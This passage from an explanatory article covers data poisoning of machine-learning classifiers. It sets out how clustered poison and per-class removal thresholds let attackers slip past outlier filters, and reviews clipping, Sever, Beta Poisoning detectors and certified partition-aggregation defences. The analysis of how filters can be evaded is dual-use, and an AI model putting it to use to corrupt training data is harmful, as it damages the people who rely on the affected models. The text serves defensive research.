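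A real victim has to calculate the averages from the poisoned data. Nineteen red-labeled points at x = 4 would move the red average from −1.5 to about 0.9. The poison would then be 3.1 away from it and the genuine red points 2.4 away, so the filter would struggle to separate them by distance. But the poison in this example makes up 43% of the red-labeled points. At a ratio of 3% the averages hardly move, and Koh and colleagues increased the error on Enron by only a few more percentage points when they accounted for this shift.

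At a ratio of 30%, the shift in the filter's averages matters a great deal. On the digits 1 and 7, their influence attack raised the error by 1.1 points when it treated the filter as fixed and by 7.5 points when it allowed for the shift. They note that a specialised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which deliberately moves the averages, raised the error by 39 points. Attacks at that ratio had done little against a filter that used the true averages.

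### Clustered poison

The last three filters on the list are weak against tightly grouped poison. Each poisoned point has close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps it. The data's main directions of variation tend to include the group, and a model is more likely to fit many points in one place than a single stray one. Grouping the poison does not help against the class-centre and slab filters, which depend only on where a point lies relative to its class average.

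For a two-class linear model, clustering need not weaken the attack either, because two distinct points are enough. On Enron, a version of the influence attack that spread its poison out could not raise the error above 11% against the loss and singular-vector filters. The clustered version reached at least 18.3% against all five. (It also handled whole-number word counts better, but that was worth only a few points.)

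### A separate limit for each label

Because each label has its own threshold, a filter restricts some labels more than others. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with one important feature, positive-labeled inputs could go up to 1 and negative-labeled ones down to −2, so the attacker needed 50 positive poisons or 25 negative ones. A filter that stopped negative-labeled inputs at −1 would raise the number of negative poisons needed to 50, and the attacker would no longer have a reason to prefer negative labels. When a filter removes a fixed percentage of each class, a class with widely scattered clean examples gets a looser threshold, so the attacker can use more extreme poisons with that label.

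The percentage also limits how much poison the filter can remove. Suppose there are 500 clean examples of each class and 30 poisons. If the poisons are split evenly between two classes, each label has 515 examples and the filter removes about 25 of them, enough to catch all 15 poisons if they look the most unusual. If all 30 poisons have the same label, the filter removes about 26 of that label's 530 examples, so at least four poisons survive. In a rare class with 50 clean examples and 30 poisons, the filter removes only four examples. A removal rate that seems high enough for the whole dataset can therefore be far too low for one class, and raising it discards more clean examples from every class.

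### Clipping and Sever

A defence that takes less computation is to reject inputs that could not be real, such as images with impossible pixel values. Lu and colleagues tested the Gradient Canceling attack on MNIST with and without clipping, which forces the poison into the range of the clean images. They also tested Sever, a defence that computes each training example's gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the examples whose gradients are outliers in that direction. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points.

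| Model | Ratio ε | Unclipped | Clipped | Unclipped, after Sever | Clipped, after Sever |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
| | 0.1 | 63.83 | 26.77 | 59.79 | 25.53 |
| | 1 | 67.01 | 28.99 | 65.01 | 27.89 |
| Fully connected network | 0.03 | 6.10 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
| | 0.1 | 9.77 | 5.10 | 7.66 | 4.46 |
| | 1 | 12.05 | 6.53 | 10.02 | 6.11 |
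| Convolutional network | 0.03 | 9.55 | 5.87 | 5.55 | 4.36 |
| | 0.1 | 20.10 | 12.50 | 16.55 | 11.32 |
| | 1 | 23.80 | 13.32 | 21.05 | 12.51 |

(The first figure differs slightly from the 22.97 given earlier because the paper prints both.)

Clipping removes between 38% and 58% of the damage, but its effect on the number of poisons an attacker needs varies much more. For the fully connected network, unclipped poison at a ratio of 3% does 6.10 points of damage, while clipped poison at 10% does 5.10, so the attacker needs more than three times as much poison to do the same harm. For logistic regression, clipped poison at a ratio of 100% does less than half the damage of unclipped poison at 10%.

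Sever works best against small amounts of unclipped poison. It recovers 42–47% of the lost accuracy when the poison equals 3% of the clean data, but only 3–17% when it equals 100%, probably because poison that makes up half the training set no longer stands out. Sever adds little once the poison is clipped. For logistic regression at 3%, it recovers 9.98 points of accuracy without clipping and 1.62 with it, so the two defences seem to stop mostly the same images. The number of examples Sever removed depended on the poison ratio, which a real defender would have to guess.

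Lu and colleagues tried two other defences, which were less effective. Removing examples with suspicious influence scores always recovered less than one point, and training on randomly altered copies of the data recovered at most 0.2 points.

### Defences against Beta Poisoning

Gulciftci and Gursoy designed four tests based on the tight cluster of examples that Beta Poisoning leaves near the average of the attacked class. The first reverses the nearest-neighbour filter, flagging an example if its average distance to the nearest tenth of the dataset is unusually small. The second and third flag examples suspiciously close to the average of the opposite class, one using a fixed threshold and the other grouping the distances into clusters. The fourth compares the most common label among an example's nearest tenth of the data with the most common label among its nearest fifth.

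On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20% poison, the two threshold rules made no mistakes. The clustering rule also made none on MNIST and caught all the poison on CIFAR-10, but about 5% of the images it flagged there were clean. The label comparison caught at least 98% of the poison, but 45% of the images it flagged on MNIST were clean. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the threshold and clustering rules still caught 97–98% of the poison with almost no false alarms.

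The experiments used only one poison rate, 20%, and the reversed nearest-neighbour rule may depend on it. At that rate, the nearest tenth of the data to a poisoned point can consist entirely of other poisoned points. A poison set smaller than a tenth of the data cannot fill that neighbourhood, so the poisoned points' average distances to their neighbours would be larger and harder to tell from those of clean points. Gulciftci and Gursoy also leave open how well the rules would work against an attacker who knows them.

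### Certified numbers

All these results concern particular attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction, whatever the poison looks like and however the attacker divides it between classes. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a proof from a vote:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, using nothing but the example itself.
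2. The victim trains a separate model on each part.
3. For a new input, every model votes and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose that 700 of 1,200 models call an image a 7, 400 call it a 1 and the rest choose other digits. The lead is 300 votes. One poison can at most turn a vote for 7 into a vote for 1, which shortens the lead by two. After 149 such changes the 7 is still ahead, and the 150th produces a tie, which the rule settles in favour of the lower digit. Fewer than 150 additions therefore cannot change the prediction. In general, the safe number is

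$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\,(n_{c'} + [c' < c])}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and the bracket is 1 if the rival c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, so in this case 74 altered examples are safe.

If the attacker can only flip labels, the victim can still trust the images. All the models in the ensemble can then share features learned from all the images without using the labels, which makes each model more accurate. The table gives Levine and Feizi's median certificates, the largest number of changes at which the ensemble provably still classifies at least half the test images correctly.

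| Dataset | Attacker's changes | Parts | Median certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Additions or removals | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| | Additions or removals | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| | Label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions or removals | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| | Label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% |
| German road signs | Additions or removals | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
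| | Label flips | 400 | 176 | 95.80% |

When the training set is split into 3,000 parts, adding any 509 images, equal to 0.85% of the original set, cannot push MNIST accuracy below 50%. The true worst case is probably milder, because the certificate lets the attacker design a new poison set for each test image, while an availability attacker has to damage them all with one set. The road-sign result is stronger when measured by class. The dataset has 43 classes with about 900 images each on average, so 176 flips could mislabel about a fifth of an average class.

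On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine images added to the 50,000 training images, or 0.018%. Gradient Canceling needed a poisoning ratio of 3% to lower a ResNet-18's accuracy by 14 points, and the theory does not explain the large gap between 0.018% and 3%.

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k parts, but leaves less data for each model. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the clean accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 99.13% to 95.53% with 1,200 parts and 93.15% with 3,000. An attack at a poisoning ratio of 0.8% then took 2.77 points off the single network and 1.66 off the 1,200-part ensemble, but the ensemble still ended lower, at 93.87% against 96.36%. Logistic regression loses less accuracy from partitioning, and under attack it reached 86.65% with the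 defence and 84.10% without it.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by letting each example contribute to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N can tolerate a number of poisons roughly proportional to N/n. Harder tasks, which need more clean examples, would therefore be easier to poison. The conjecture would also limit further gains in defence. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data would already be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as little data as possible.

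These certificates assume that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label flips each model can withstand. If ten models vote 8 to 2, an attacker has to change three votes to force a tie. If changing each vote takes 40 flips, the result is guaranteed against fewer than 120 flips. The older certificates would guarantee it only against fewer than three.

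With this method, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. These medians are evidence against heavy partitioning, though they are lower than Levine and Feizi's, which came from different models. Some of a single unpartitioned model's CIFAR-10 predictions were provably safe against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's 1,000-part ensemble can certify at most 500. The exact results hold for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate.

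Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a small random sample of the data, with noise added. If 1% of the data are poisoned, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no poison. For the digits 1 and 7, some of their certificates hold even when the attacker alters 3.5% of the training examples, including their labels, provided each image changes only slightly. On ten-digit MNIST, doubling the permitted change left the certificate hardly better than the one for unlimited changes. The method covers altered examples, not added ones, and requires training 10,000 models for MNIST.

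### Why regularisation can help the attacker

A penalty on large weights limits how far one example can pull the model, but it can also help an attacker who adds examples, as Koh and colleagues' tests on Enron showed. The penalty makes it harder for the model to fit both the poison and the clean data.

To see how this can happen, add a second feature to the red and blue example that is 1 for poisoned points and 0 for clean ones, and place 19 red-labeled poisons at x = 4. With little regularisation, the model can give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −5. Each poison then scores 4 − 5 = −1, which is red as its label requires, and every clean point is still on the correct side. Adding more poison of this kind changes nothing. A very strong penalty keeps both weights close to zero, where all the examples pull about equally hard for their size. The first weight then takes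 the sign of

$$50 \times 1.5 - 19 \times 4 = -1$$

and the model misclassifies every clean point.

Koh and colleagues suggest that defenders might want less regularisation than they would otherwise choose, even though regularising the victim model more strongly than the attacker's surrogate can expose poison designed to pass a loss filter. Other mismatches between the two models can also expose it.

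Mohgaonkar and colleagues, by contrast, count strong regularisation as a protection against label flips. In their support vector machines, strong enough regularisation gives every training example the same weight whatever its label, and an attacker who flips labels can only reverse existing contributions. The two positions are compatible because an attacker who adds examples can choose inputs that contribute far more than a typical clean one. In the example above, each poison at x = 4 outweighs more than two clean points. Clipping inputs to the clean range, −1.5 to 1.5, would raise the number of poisons needed against the heavily regularised model from 19 to 51.
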